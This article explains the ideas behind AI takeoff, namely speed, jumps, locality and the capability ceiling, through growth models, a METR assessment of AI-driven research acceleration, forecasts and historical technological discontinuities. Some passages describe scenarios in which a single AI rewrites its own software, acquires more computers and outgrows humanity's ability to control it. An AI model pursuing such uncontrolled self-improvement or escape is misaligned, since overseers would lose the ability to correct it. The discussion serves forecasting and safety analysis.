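# AI takeoff speed, locality and the ceiling of AI capability as separate questions

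## Four questions asked under the name of takeoff

AI takeoff is the period in which artificial intelligence (AI) goes from roughly human-level ability to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the best humans at virtually every cognitive task. People who study takeoff have mostly argued about whether it will be fast or slow, and part of the argument persists because they use "fast" and "slow" to mean several different things.

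Two people who both say they expect a slow takeoff can mean different things. One may expect AI to improve steadily, without a sudden leap, and reach superintelligence within a few years. The other may expect AI never to become very powerful. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about AI forecasting on the blog Planned Obsolescence, describes both expectations in *Not all short timelines are created equal* (2026). On what specialists call the "slow" view, the world still goes from automated science to something unrecognisable in a matter of years. Many people who do not worry about AI causing human extinction expect much less, perhaps a modest speeding-up of research or only enough help to keep it from stagnating. Cotra first describes this second group as expecting a very slow takeoff and later as expecting none. The two are easy to confuse because a very slow rise and a rise that has stopped look alike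 for a long time.

Calling an AI takeoff "slow" conflates four questions: how fast capability grows, whether it grows smoothly or in jumps, whether one project or many take part, and where growth stops. The answer to one doesn't settle the others. Growth can be fast but smooth, or gradual overall with a sudden jump partway through. In either case, one project or many could be involved, and capability could level off early or continue to the highest level possible.

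Takeoff speed is how quickly capability rises from one stated level to another in calendar time. Capability here means what an AI system can do, as measured on some stated scale. The measured speed depends on the choice of scale and levels. Tom Davidson, who modelled takeoff for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, mostly uses AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks as the lower level and 100% as the upper one. In his *Takeoff speeds report*, he weights each task by what people earned doing it in 2020.

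A jump, or discontinuity, is an advance far larger than the earlier trend predicted. Its size can be measured in years of progress at the old rate. If scores on a test had been rising by five points a year and one new system added fifty, that would be a ten-year jump. Fast progress is not a jump if it follows the earlier trend. Matthew Barnett gives an example in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff* (2019). Generative adversarial networks, an early kind of image-making AI, produced poor black-and-white pictures of faces in 2014 and nearly photorealistic ones by late 2018. This progress was fast, but no single project went far beyond the one before it. Each paper made small improvements and used more computing power.

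Locality is the degree to which the rise happens in one system, developer or country and leaves the rest behind. It appears as a gap between the leader's curve and everyone else's, so a single curve cannot show it. The gap can open without a jump. Barnett gives the example of the rifle, which improved a little each decade and still gave a large advantage to the nations rich enough to manufacture it.

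The ceiling is the level at which capability stops rising for any reason, such as physical limits or investors losing interest. If the ceiling is below the upper level b, the time from a to b is undefined, because C never reaches b. Strictly speaking, someone who expects AI to level off short of superintelligence has no view on how fast AI will reach it, though people often describe this position as a belief in slow takeoff.

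Two further distinctions cause confusion. The first is between how fast AI rises and when the rise begins, which the field discusses as "timelines". The rise could start late and be fast, or start early and be slow. Davidson draws the second distinction, between the takeoff of AI capabilities and the takeoff of AI's impact on the world, and points out that either could be faster. If capability rose quickly but regulation and safety worries kept AI out of most workplaces, and those obstacles gave way over several decades, the impact would rise slowly. If businesses adopted each new generation of AI with less delay than the last, the impact would rise faster than the capability.

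### Recursive self-improvement and effective compute

Most expectations of a very fast takeoff rest on one mechanism, whose original version appears in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965). I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on early computers, imagined a machine far better than the cleverest human at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design better machines than people can, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion".

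The loop in which AI does part or all of the research that produces better AI is now called recursive self-improvement. It differs from ordinary technical progress because, as Salamon (2011) puts it, the AI "improves the thing that does the improving". The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky compared it to investing. In his post *Hard Takeoff* (2008), somebody who holds a bond and spends the interest receives the same sum each year, so the total grows as a straight line, y = mt. Somebody who reinvests the interest in more bonds has dy/dt = my, whose solution is the compound-interest curve y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky thought that an AI rewriting its own methods would depart even further from the straight line. He expected the process either to die out because improvements stopped yielding further improvements, or to run away, since a gentle curve would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength.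 A reader commented under the post that m can take any value and that the equation doesn't distinguish fast growth from slow. That seems right about the equation, since compounding alone doesn't determine how much calendar time the growth takes.

Feedback of equal strength can run at very different speeds, depending on how long each round takes. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) disclaims any argument by analogy but describes the first man-made nuclear chain reaction, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in 1942. The average number of new neutrons that one neutron brings about is called k. Below 1 the reaction dies away, and above 1 it grows. Fermi's pile ran at k = 1.0006, and its neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow only because 0.6% of the neutrons came out late, from the further breakdown of fission products. Had the same k held for the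 neutrons released at once, they would have doubled every tenth of a second, 1,200 times as fast. For AI, the length of a round is the generation time, which is the time from an AI system to the improved system it helps to build.

A self-improvement loop can also level off at a low level of capability. Suppose an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gains only log(w) in performance, then reinvests the gain. With w = 1,000 and natural logarithms, the first round yields about 6.908. Adding that to the original 1,000 and repeating the process yields about 6.915, and further rounds change the result very little. Yudkowsky calls this outcome an "intelligence fizzle". In his sketch, engineers can build an AI as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, but millions of copies accomplish little more than one, and life goes on mostly as before.

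Yudkowsky compares the fizzle with two other scenarios. In an "intelligence combustion", AI gradually takes over more of the world's mental work and the whole economy speeds up together. In an "intelligence explosion", a single AI rewrites its software, gets more computers and soon has technology that nobody else has. Each scenario combines answers to all four questions. The fizzle has a low ceiling, the combustion is smooth and widely shared, and the explosion is fast and local and reaches a very high level of capability. He acknowledges that the spectrum across them "compresses several different dimensions of potentially independent variance".

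Better AI can come from more computing power or from better software. Effective compute puts both on one scale by multiplying the amount of computing power by the efficiency of the software that uses it. If new algorithms reach the same result with a tenth of the computation, the same chips supply ten times the effective compute. A developer who also triples its number of chips has thirty times as much. Open Philanthropy's summary of Davidson's report uses the measure to estimate how far AI has to go before it can perform all cognitive tasks. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) describes the same conversion in an earlier report by Cotra, who in 2020 translated expected progress in algorithms into an equivalent increase in computing power for training. Because effective compute is an input, two people can agree on how fast it will grow but disagree about how much capability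 will grow as a result.

### How the words came to be mixed

Good's passage describes machines that design better machines and end up far more intelligent than humans. It gives no timescale, though the word "explosion" suggests speed. By the late 1990s writers were speaking of hard and soft takeoffs, as Vinge (1998) did in *Singularity*, a message to a mailing list. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and novelist, had popularised the term "singularity" for the arrival of superhuman intelligence and the hard-to-foresee changes that would follow. His message listed three possibilities: a hard takeoff, a soft takeoff, and no singularity. He thus distinguished machines never getting very far from machines getting there gradually. He would have bet first on a very hard takeoff "with fine-grained distribution", meaning one that arises in a web of many small devices, so he did not think a sudden rise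 required a single powerful machine.

The distinctions blurred soon afterwards. In the slides for *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*, Vinge (2005) combined speed and suddenness in one definition: a soft takeoff lasts years, while a hard one takes perhaps less than 100 hours and comes without obvious precursors. In March 2008, Brad Templeton's *Better word than "singularity"* proposed replacing "the singularity" with "the takeoff", partly because people in the field already knew of hard and soft takeoffs.

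Later that year Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson held a long debate on the blog Overcoming Bias. Dai and Crowley describe it in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* as centred on the likelihood of a hard takeoff, or "foom". AISafety.info notes that both men expected very fast change eventually. They differed over whether it would come suddenly in one place or more gradually across many. Yudkowsky treated the questions separately. In his *Hard Takeoff* post he left locality for the next day, and remarked in passing that physical limits exist but do not alter the prediction if they lie far above the human brain. But the label that stuck covered all of these questions, and anybody who rejected one part seemed to belong to the "soft" or "slow" side.

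In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom sorted takeoffs purely by clock time, from minutes or days up to decades or centuries, as the reading guide *Superintelligence 6* sets out. In 2018 the AI researcher Paul Christiano redefined a "slow" takeoff as one in which world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. This definition concerns smoothness, since it requires a period of moderately rapid change before the period of extreme change. An economy that doubled in four years and then in one would meet the definition.

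More definitions followed. Eric Drexler, an engineer, expects AI to arrive as a large collection of specialised services. Tobias Baumann, who writes on AI's long-term risks, would rather track how much of the economy AI runs. The table sorts the main proposals by the question each concerns.

| Definition | What it turns on | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Yudkowsky's hard takeoff | One AI quickly outgrows the world's ability to control it | Speed, jumps and locality together |
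| Hanson's "slow" takeoff | No project's AI gets far ahead of all the others | Locality |
| Bostrom's slow, moderate and fast takeoff | Clock time from human level to far beyond humanity's combined intellect | Speed |
| Christiano's slow takeoff | A four-year doubling of world output comes before a one-year doubling | Jumps, on the scale of economic output |
| Barnett's continuous takeoff | Progress stays roughly where past progress pointed | Jumps |
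| Drexler's AI services | Separate systems master separate tasks before any one system masters them all | Locality |
| Baumann's soft takeoff | How quickly the share of economic activity due to autonomous AI rises | Speed, on the scale of economic share |
| "No takeoff" | World economic growth never accelerates to a very high rate, perhaps 30% a year | Height, but of economic growth |

"No takeoff", in the last row, is a belief about the economy, and it is compatible with superintelligence. Machines could surpass people at every mental task while growth stayed ordinary, for instance because the law kept them out of most industries or because other inputs were scarce. In the growth model in Davidson's *Takeoff speeds report*, even unlimited mental labour raises output only about fourfold if the stock of physical capital and the level of technology stay fixed. Davidson does not regard either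 as fixed, so this is not a forecast of stagnation, but it shows that growth figures can be a poor guide to what AI is able to do.

None of the eight definitions concerns the ceiling of AI capability, and most assume it is high. *AI Takeoff*, a reference page from the forum LessWrong, defines takeoff as ending with AI that is superintelligent and able to control the fate of civilisation. The same page treats "slow" and "soft" as synonyms. In that vocabulary, someone who thinks AI will stop well short of such power can only call this view "no takeoff", which already has an economic meaning, or "slow", which already has at least three meanings.

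### The complaint about "slow"

Christiano pointed out the oddity of his usage in the heading "Slower takeoff means faster progress". He thought that if AI improves smoothly, it will change the world earlier, because weaker systems will already be useful. Yudkowsky, going through the essay in 2021, thought it disingenuous to phrase the disagreement that way. Others who accept Christiano's argument have asked for a different word, because newcomers hear "slow takeoff" and assume there is plenty of time.

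A smooth rise in AI capability may bring advanced AI sooner than a sharp one. If AI improves gradually, partly capable systems can help with AI research and bring the later stages forward, whereas before a sharp rise AI contributes little to its own development until near the end. Davidson's report finds that, for a given difficulty of building human-level AI, a faster takeoff means a longer wait for the same reason. Scott Alexander's review of the report, *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* in Astral Codex Ten, compares a gradual rise to the face of Everest, which is continuous but still dangerously steep.

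Agreeing on a replacement has proved harder. Barnett, in *Misconceptions about continuous takeoff*, prefers "continuous", arguing that the important strategic question is whether a project breaks the earlier trend. Critics of the word answer that a curve can be mathematically continuous and still rise almost vertically. It is also unclear which past trend to extrapolate, since anyone who had extended eighteenth-century growth into the nineteenth century would have missed the Industrial Revolution. Others prefer "smooth" and "sharp". Some people have given up on paired adjectives and state a starting level, an end level and the number of years they expect in between.

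## How fast capability rises

A forecaster can name a starting level, a final level and the years between them without settling how to measure capability. In chess, for example, researchers usually rate programs in Elo points, and on that scale the programs have improved at a roughly steady rate. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Elo is the logarithm of a more basic measure, which comes from the odds of one player beating another. If a program gains 100 Elo points every year, its growth is linear when measured by its rating and exponential when measured by its odds against a fixed opponent, which multiply by about 1.8 each year.

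A score can also become infinite without the AI becoming infinitely capable. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, measures a "time horizon", the length of task that a model completes in half its attempts, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. Ord likens this to the average time a machine runs between failures. If a model stopped making mistakes on the kind of task being measured, its time horizon would become infinite, while its percentage of correct answers would reach 100. The model might still learn slowly or lack creativity.

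### Clock time and years of progress

Bostrom classifies takeoffs by clock time. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, a moderate one months or years, and a slow one decades or centuries. He drew the lines roughly where people's chances of responding change. In a takeoff lasting days, people would have to rely on preparations they had already made. Over decades, they could build new institutions and try several policies.

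Takeoff is hard to measure in clock time because it is unclear when to start and stop the clock. People usually start it at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as able as people across the board, and stop it at superintelligence. In *Takeoff speeds rule everything around me*, Cotra (2026) finds both terms imprecise. She suspects that people who expect AGI within a year or two often mean a mild version of it. They would then be starting the clock early, which makes the takeoff they describe look longer.

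Cotra prefers to measure AI's effect on the outside world. Her baseline is the average pace at which scientists and engineers have advanced fields such as batteries, materials, robotics and spacecraft over the last 20 years or so. She then supposes that AI becomes able to do all of their intellectual work in 2028, and asks how many years of progress at that baseline pace these fields would make in each calendar year. A value of 1 would mean the pace hasn't changed, and a value of 100 would mean a century of progress every year. Christiano's definition, which uses doublings of world output, also measures effects on the outside world.

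On the fast view, AI that has fully taken over AI research improves itself into something vastly superhuman within months, while physical technology hardly changes. The new AI then takes only days, weeks or months to create things that would have taken people centuries, such as molecular nanotechnology. On the slow view, AI also improves AI at an accelerating rate, but only once machines can do the physical work of making chips and everything else AI depends on. The change is then more gradual, and people see signs of it in the physical world before AI can do all of a scientist's job. On the third view, there is no takeoff, and the reading stays close to 1.

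Cotra's measure combines how fast AI capability rises with how high it gets. Suppose physical technology is advancing only 1.2 times as fast as before, ten years after AI automates science. AI might be improving very slowly, might have stopped improving soon after it matched human scientists, or might be superintelligent but held up by slow physical work. Someone who predicts "no takeoff" on this measure may therefore expect a slow rise, a low ceiling or neither.

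### Effort, difficulty and the growth equation

Bostrom also proposed a way to think about what sets the speed. He wrote the rate at which a system's intelligence grows as a ratio:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. The rate of improvement equals optimization power divided by recalcitrance. Human engineers supply the effort at first. Bostrom called the point at which the system begins to supply most of it the "crossover". After that, optimization power rises with the system's intelligence, so the rate of improvement depends on whether recalcitrance rises too.

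Call the system's capability A, and suppose that the effort is proportional to A. If difficulty stays constant, the rate of growth is proportional to A. If difficulty rises in step with A, the two cancel and the rate is constant. If each improvement makes the next one easier, so that difficulty falls as 1/A, the rate is proportional to A². One equation covers all of these cases:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here k is a constant, and the exponent r measures how strongly present capability feeds into further growth. The exponent determines how long each doubling takes compared with the one before. In every case in the table, the first doubling takes two years.

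| r | First four doublings, in years | Time for ten doublings (about a thousandfold) | Shape of the curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2, 4, 8, 16 | 2,046 years | Straight line |
| 0.5 | 2, 2.8, 4, 5.7 | 150 years | Quadratic |
| 1 | 2, 2, 2, 2 | 20 years | Exponential |
| 1.1 | 2, 1.9, 1.7, 1.6 | 15 years | Vertical at about year 30 |
| 2 | 2, 1, 0.5, 0.25 | Just under 4 years | Vertical at year 4 |

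Each doubling takes longer than the last when r is below 1, the same time when r is exactly 1, and less time when r is above 1. In the last case, an endless series of doublings fits into a finite time, so the curve rises towards a vertical asymptote at a definite date. Ord calls this kind of growth "singular". He doubts that people in the field believe capability will become infinite. They expect the equation to stop fitting before that date, perhaps after a very large rise.

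Economists have a theory of where r comes from. In a model published by Charles Jones in 1995, the rate of new discoveries is

dA/dt = δL^λ A^(1−β)

where L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. The number β is above 0 because the easy ideas go first. With a fixed number of human researchers, this gives less than exponential growth. But if AI does the research, the amount of labour is the amount of computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the software, which is A itself. Putting that into the equation with computing power held fixed gives r = 1 + λ − β. Growth is then faster than exponential whenever λ is larger than β.

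Many forecasters use the letter r for a different number, the returns to research, which in this model equals λ/β. This is the number of times AI software doubles when research input doubles once. If λ is 0.5 and β is 0.4, the exponent in the growth equation is 1.1 and the returns to research are 1.25. Both numbers pass 1 where λ equals β.

### Generation time

The growth equation treats improvement as continuous, with each small gain in capability feeding back immediately, but real feedback happens in rounds. In Ord's example of a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker, the sound takes about a tenth of a second to reach the microphone, so the howl gets louder in steps. Similarly, an AI developer has to design, train and test a model before it can help build the next one, and each round can take months.

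If every round takes at least some fixed time, however short, only a finite number of rounds can finish before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, so capability stays finite on every date, however large the gains become. In the smooth equation, an exponent of 2 produces a vertical asymptote. If the AI instead adds A² to its capability in each round of fixed length, growth is still far faster than exponential, but there is no asymptote.

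Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires generation times to shrink so quickly that infinitely many of them add up to a finite total, and capability to grow without limit over those rounds. Large gains per round cannot make up for rounds that shrink too slowly. If the nth round takes 1/n of a year, the total time is infinite, and there is no asymptote even if each round multiplies A by 2^A. If the nth round instead takes 1/n^1.01 of a year, the total is finite, and an asymptote appears even if the nth round adds only 1/n to A.

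Ray Solomonoff, an early AI theorist, gave the classic example in 1985. Computers had been doubling in speed every two years. Suppose that AI running on those computers takes over the work of making them faster. The first doubling takes two years. The AI researchers then think twice as fast, so the second takes one year, the third six months and the fourth three months. These doublings end after 2, 3, 3.5 and 3.75 years, and even an unlimited number of them would fit within four years.

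Now suppose that no doubling can take less than a month, perhaps because a factory needs that long to make new chips. The first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months, so after 46.5 months computers are 32 times as fast as at the start. The sixth would take about three weeks without the limit, but it takes a month, and so does every later one. From then on growth is ordinary exponential growth, and nothing special happens at year 4. Twelve doublings a year still multiply speed by 4,096. If the minimum were six months, speed would only quadruple each year.

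Ord thinks some minimum is very likely. Feedback loops in AI research take anywhere from seconds (an AI rewriting the software tools around it) to months (better training methods) to decades (a new way of printing chips). The shortest loops improve only a small part of the whole and would probably run out of gains if nothing else changed. He finds it plausible that AI progress will move from exponential growth at human speed to faster exponential growth at machine speed, with the growth rate climbing in between, and then level off at one of several possible ceilings.

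Rising growth rates alone don't show that AI capability would become infinite by some finite date. If some measure of AI grew by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and the pattern continued, it would eventually outgrow any exponential but still be finite at every date. Progress could also be dangerously fast without following a special curve. If AI only made research ten times as fast as people could manage alone, each year would bring a decade's worth of progress.

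### A model with two conditions for an explosion

In Jones's equation, enough poor researchers can always replace a brilliant one. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), Karthik Tadepalli of the research organisation GovAI finds this implausible for AI research. The equation implies that some number of first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli therefore divides research into many tasks and separates two kinds of progress. In his model, capability is the share of AI research tasks that AI can do at all, and efficiency is the amount of research AI gets out of each unit of computing power on the tasks it can do.

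The model holds the number of human researchers and the number of chips fixed. Progress keeps accelerating only if it meets two conditions:

- On efficiency, each doubling of the total research done so far must more than double the amount of research labour that the same chips can supply.
- On capability, each doubling of the total research must more than double the output that would be possible if AI labour were unlimited and only the tasks left to people held research back.

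Fast progress in efficiency cannot make up for slow progress in capability, or the reverse. If only efficiency improves, there is ever more AI labour for the same tasks, but people remain the bottleneck on the rest. Capability gains without efficiency gains spread a fixed supply of AI labour more thinly over more tasks.

The model's formula shows how much the tasks left to humans limit research output. With the value Tadepalli uses for how poorly one task substitutes for another, unlimited AI labour on half of the tasks would raise total output about sixfold if all the human researchers moved to the other half. If AI could do 90% of the tasks, the maximum would be about 370-fold.

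Tadepalli estimates both returns from recent data. The main evidence for capability is METR's time horizon, which has doubled every four to seven months. The estimated return is 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). Both estimates are above 1, though efficiency only barely, and either return could be below 1. An explosion follows in 49% of simulations that draw the uncertain inputs at random.

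The 49% depends heavily on how fast software has been getting more efficient, and existing estimates of that rate differ by a factor of ten. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The model also leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and for training new models. A shortage for either purpose could prevent an explosion even where both conditions hold. Tadepalli's smooth equations allow capability to become infinite in a finite time. Ord's minimum generation time would rule that out, though growth could still accelerate.

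### What METR measured at Anthropic

In the autumn of 2026 METR examined how much AI was already speeding up AI research at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. It published the results on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models for the work.

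The main scale was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into one number. METR compared how fast that number had risen since October 2025 with how fast it rose from March 2024 to October 2025.

| Estimate | Speed relative to the earlier period |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement, for well-specified tasks | About 2 times; 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |
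| Anthropic's index scores | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Anthropic's index scores under other choices of analysis | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers | 1.4 times |

Anthropic progressed at 1.9 times its old rate, making about as much progress in one year as it previously would have in two. The range from other choices of analysis is more informative than the 95% interval because it includes the possibility that the rate hardly changed. The figure across all developers is lower, which METR says may be because Anthropic's earlier figures were understated or because its models are less tuned to the tests than its rivals' models.

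METR guesses that most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, is due to AI. It is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025. AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" there.

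Outsiders cannot check most of this. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR says it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. The removed material included estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capability and safety work. METR disclosed that one member of its team had received a job offer from Anthropic during this period and declined it, and that a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work.

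A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger speed-up of the researchers themselves. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, estimates its size in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. If training compute keeps growing at its old rate, algorithms have to improve two to three times as fast, by her estimate, to double the growth rate of effective compute. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and experiments have not sped up, labour has to be multiplied by the square of that number, or four to nine. Several months of faster progress have also used up the easier ideas, which raises her estimate to about ten times. Anthropic's staff informally put their speed-up at about twelve times.

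Cotra asks readers to imagine each researcher living through ten days for every day that passes in the outside world. A team of ten ordinary researchers would achieve much less than one such researcher, because they would have to coordinate. Her figure is very uncertain, as she says, and it would be lower if AI accounted for less of the acceleration than METR believes.

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist proposes a different cause in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread opened in 2024). OpenAI's scores began to rise about twice as fast in 2024, when developers learned to train models to reason at length before answering. AI agents were too weak then to have contributed much to this speedup. Anthropic's scores showed no such change in 2024 but showed a similar one in late 2025. Anthropic may have got the same one-off improvement a year later, in which case its progress would continue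 at the new speed without accelerating further.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports part of this account, since several measures of AI progress sped up around the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. It also warns that tasks whose results are hard to check may not have improved as much. METR attributes the current fast pace to AI but allows for other causes in late 2025, so its view is compatible with nostalgebraist's account of how the acceleration began. They disagree about what keeps progress fast now, and the material that Anthropic removed includes METR's reasons for its view.

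### Forecasts after the assessment

METR's result surprised several forecasters. Mowshowitz (2026) recalls in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times that year. The AI Futures Project, a group known for its detailed AI 2027 scenario, revised its forecasts within five days.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculate from METR's figures that AI alone was speeding progress up to 1.7 times its past rate. Crediting AI with 80% of a 90% speed-up gives about the same figure, which put the real world five months ahead of their scenario. Less than three months earlier, even in the most aggressive version of their model, the chance of reaching that speed by November 2026 had been less than 4%.

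Their main forecast is for what they call a superhuman AI researcher. A company has one when it would rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. All of the forecasters now think this will probably happen in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, previously gave it a 50% chance of happening before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

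They reached these dates by several methods:

| Method | Date for a superhuman AI researcher |
|---|---|
| The group's full model, keeping only runs in which AI speeds progress up 1.7 times in November 2026 | February 2027 (median) |
| A straight line through AI's recent gains in "research taste", the skill of choosing good experiments | July or September 2027 |
| A continuation of Anthropic's figures on how much of its research AI does | Late 2027 |
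| An exponential curve through staff estimates of their own speed-up | Mid-2028 |

The dates fall close together, but the methods are less independent than they look, since most start from data about a single company over about a year. The earliest date comes from the full model, which also includes the effect of further automation. When the forecasters also required the model to match a 1.2-times speed-up in May 2026, its predictions moved later, because this made AI's contribution grow less steeply. They have not settled why the model was originally so far off. Either AI research had become easier to automate than they assumed, or METR's estimate is too high, in which case the new forecasts are too early.

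### Bottlenecks

Sceptics argued against very fast takeoff well before these forecasts. In *The Singularity Is Further Than It Appears* (2014), the technologist and novelist Ramez Naam argued that companies are already superhuman intelligences that improve themselves. The chip-maker Intel, for example, used tens of thousands of people and huge numbers of its own processors to design better processors, and the result was steady progress over decades, without an explosion. Naam also thought that making a mind twice as intelligent is probably more than twice as hard. If that holds at every level, and a mind's research effort is proportional to its intelligence, each doubling takes longer than the last and the exponent in the growth equation is below 1.

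The history of chips supports Naam's point about difficulty. As Ord notes, keeping the doublings going took growing amounts of labour and money. That history is a weaker guide to AI doing the research, because Intel's engineers did not think twice as fast each time processor speed doubled. Solomonoff's series of shortening doublings begins only once machines do the thinking.

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, separate the invention of AI methods from product development and adoption, and look for delays in the later two stages. Factories took decades to benefit much from electric motors because owners had to reorganize their buildings and work to suit the new power source. Self-driving cars have improved slowly because developers need experience on real roads and cannot take large risks to get it. Such delays would slow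 progress on Cotra's measure of physical technology for years. They matter less inside an AI company, which can adopt its own tools as soon as they work and can often test new software in minutes.

AI research has its own bottleneck, the computing power needed for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, as Cotra assumes, a hundredfold increase in research labour makes algorithms improve only ten times as fast when the number of experiments stays the same. If labour substitutes for experiments less well than this assumption implies, the speedup has a maximum, however much labour AI adds.

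Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR looked for obstacles of this kind and found no obvious ones that would prevent further acceleration over the following year. This is evidence against an imminent halt, and METR saw far more information than the public has. But Anthropic removed the analysis of individual bottlenecks from the published version, so outsiders can't tell how close any of them is.

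## Whether capability rises smoothly or in jumps

If AI takes three years to go from human level to far beyond it, the progress could come a little every week or nearly all in a single month. People would see weaker versions at work if progress were gradual, but would have little chance to if it came in a jump. The practice of measuring a jump by how many years it would have taken at the earlier rate of progress comes from *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), a study of past technologies by AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI.

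AI Impacts measures a jump by how many years it is ahead of the earlier trend. Suppose the record was 600 five years ago and had been rising by two units a year. If a new machine scores 800, the extra 200 units equal 100 years of progress at the old rate. Only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts calls a jump of 10 to 100 years moderate and anything above that large. A jump is "robust" if the earlier trend was clear enough that no plausible continuation of it would have reached the new point.

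### Jumps in the history of technology

The researchers began with inventions that looked like jumps, such as Eli Whitney's cotton gin, then searched for historical data on what each had improved, which gave them 38 trends. Because they looked for jumps, they regard their figures as a loose upper bound on how common jumps are in similar technologies. Twenty of the trends contained a jump of at least ten years of progress. There were 88 such jumps, but most were in trends so patchy that the jump meant little. Only ten events produced jumps that were both large and robust.

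| Event | What jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| The steamship Great Eastern, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second transatlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | The same | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude reached by a man-made object | 227 |
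| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy per weight of explosive | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

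Nuclear weapons and the superconductor followed surprises in basic science. *Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) attributes the jump in the speed record for crossing the Atlantic to the limited range of early planes. The Wright brothers' first plane flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners, and planes got faster every year after that, but none could fly the roughly 1,600 miles across the ocean until 1919. The first to do it crossed at about four times the speed of the liners, so years of gradual improvement entered the record at once. Similarly, a missile that coasts most of the way can only cross an ocean if it travels at thousands of miles an hour, so the first one to cross had to break the record by a huge margin. Grace thinks someone tracking the speed of rockets could have predicted this.

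A jump measured in years of progress at the earlier rate can be very large without reaching a high level, because the same advance represents more years when earlier progress was slower. The Great Eastern weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, but it lost money for years, and about forty years passed before anybody built a larger one. After the pyramids, nobody built anything taller for nearly four thousand years. AI could likewise jump decades ahead of a slow trend and then stop. In other cases, the jump began a period of faster progress. The record temperature for superconductors rose by 0.41 degrees a year before a 1987 discovery and by 5.7 degrees a year after it.

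The study included only two trends from AI itself, and neither had a jump of ten years. One was the rating of the best chess program from 1984 to 2018. The other was the error rate in a yearly image-recognition contest, which the neural network AlexNet won in 2012 with a result that many people remember as a breakthrough. The researchers had only two earlier years of data for that contest.

### Christiano's test and his argument

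Christiano applies the question to the whole economy. His test for a slow takeoff is whether world output completes a four-year doubling before its first one-year doubling. Doubling in four years means growing by about 19% a year, compared with about 3% in recent times. He likewise expected an eight-year doubling before a two-year doubling. History mostly fits this pattern. AI Impacts looked for exceptions, in which world output doubled over some period without first having doubled over a period four times as long, and found them only before 3000 BC.

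An economy can meet Christiano's condition and still change very quickly. The post *a slow takeoff might still look fast* gives an example in which AI can replace people perfectly, so total output is human output plus AI output. In this example, human output stays at 100 and AI output triples every year.

| Year | AI output | Total output | Growth over the year before |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 101 | |
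| 1 | 4 | 104 | 2% |
| 2 | 11 | 111 | 7% |
| 3 | 33 | 133 | 20% |
| 4 | 100 | 200 | 50% |
| 5 | 300 | 400 | 100% |

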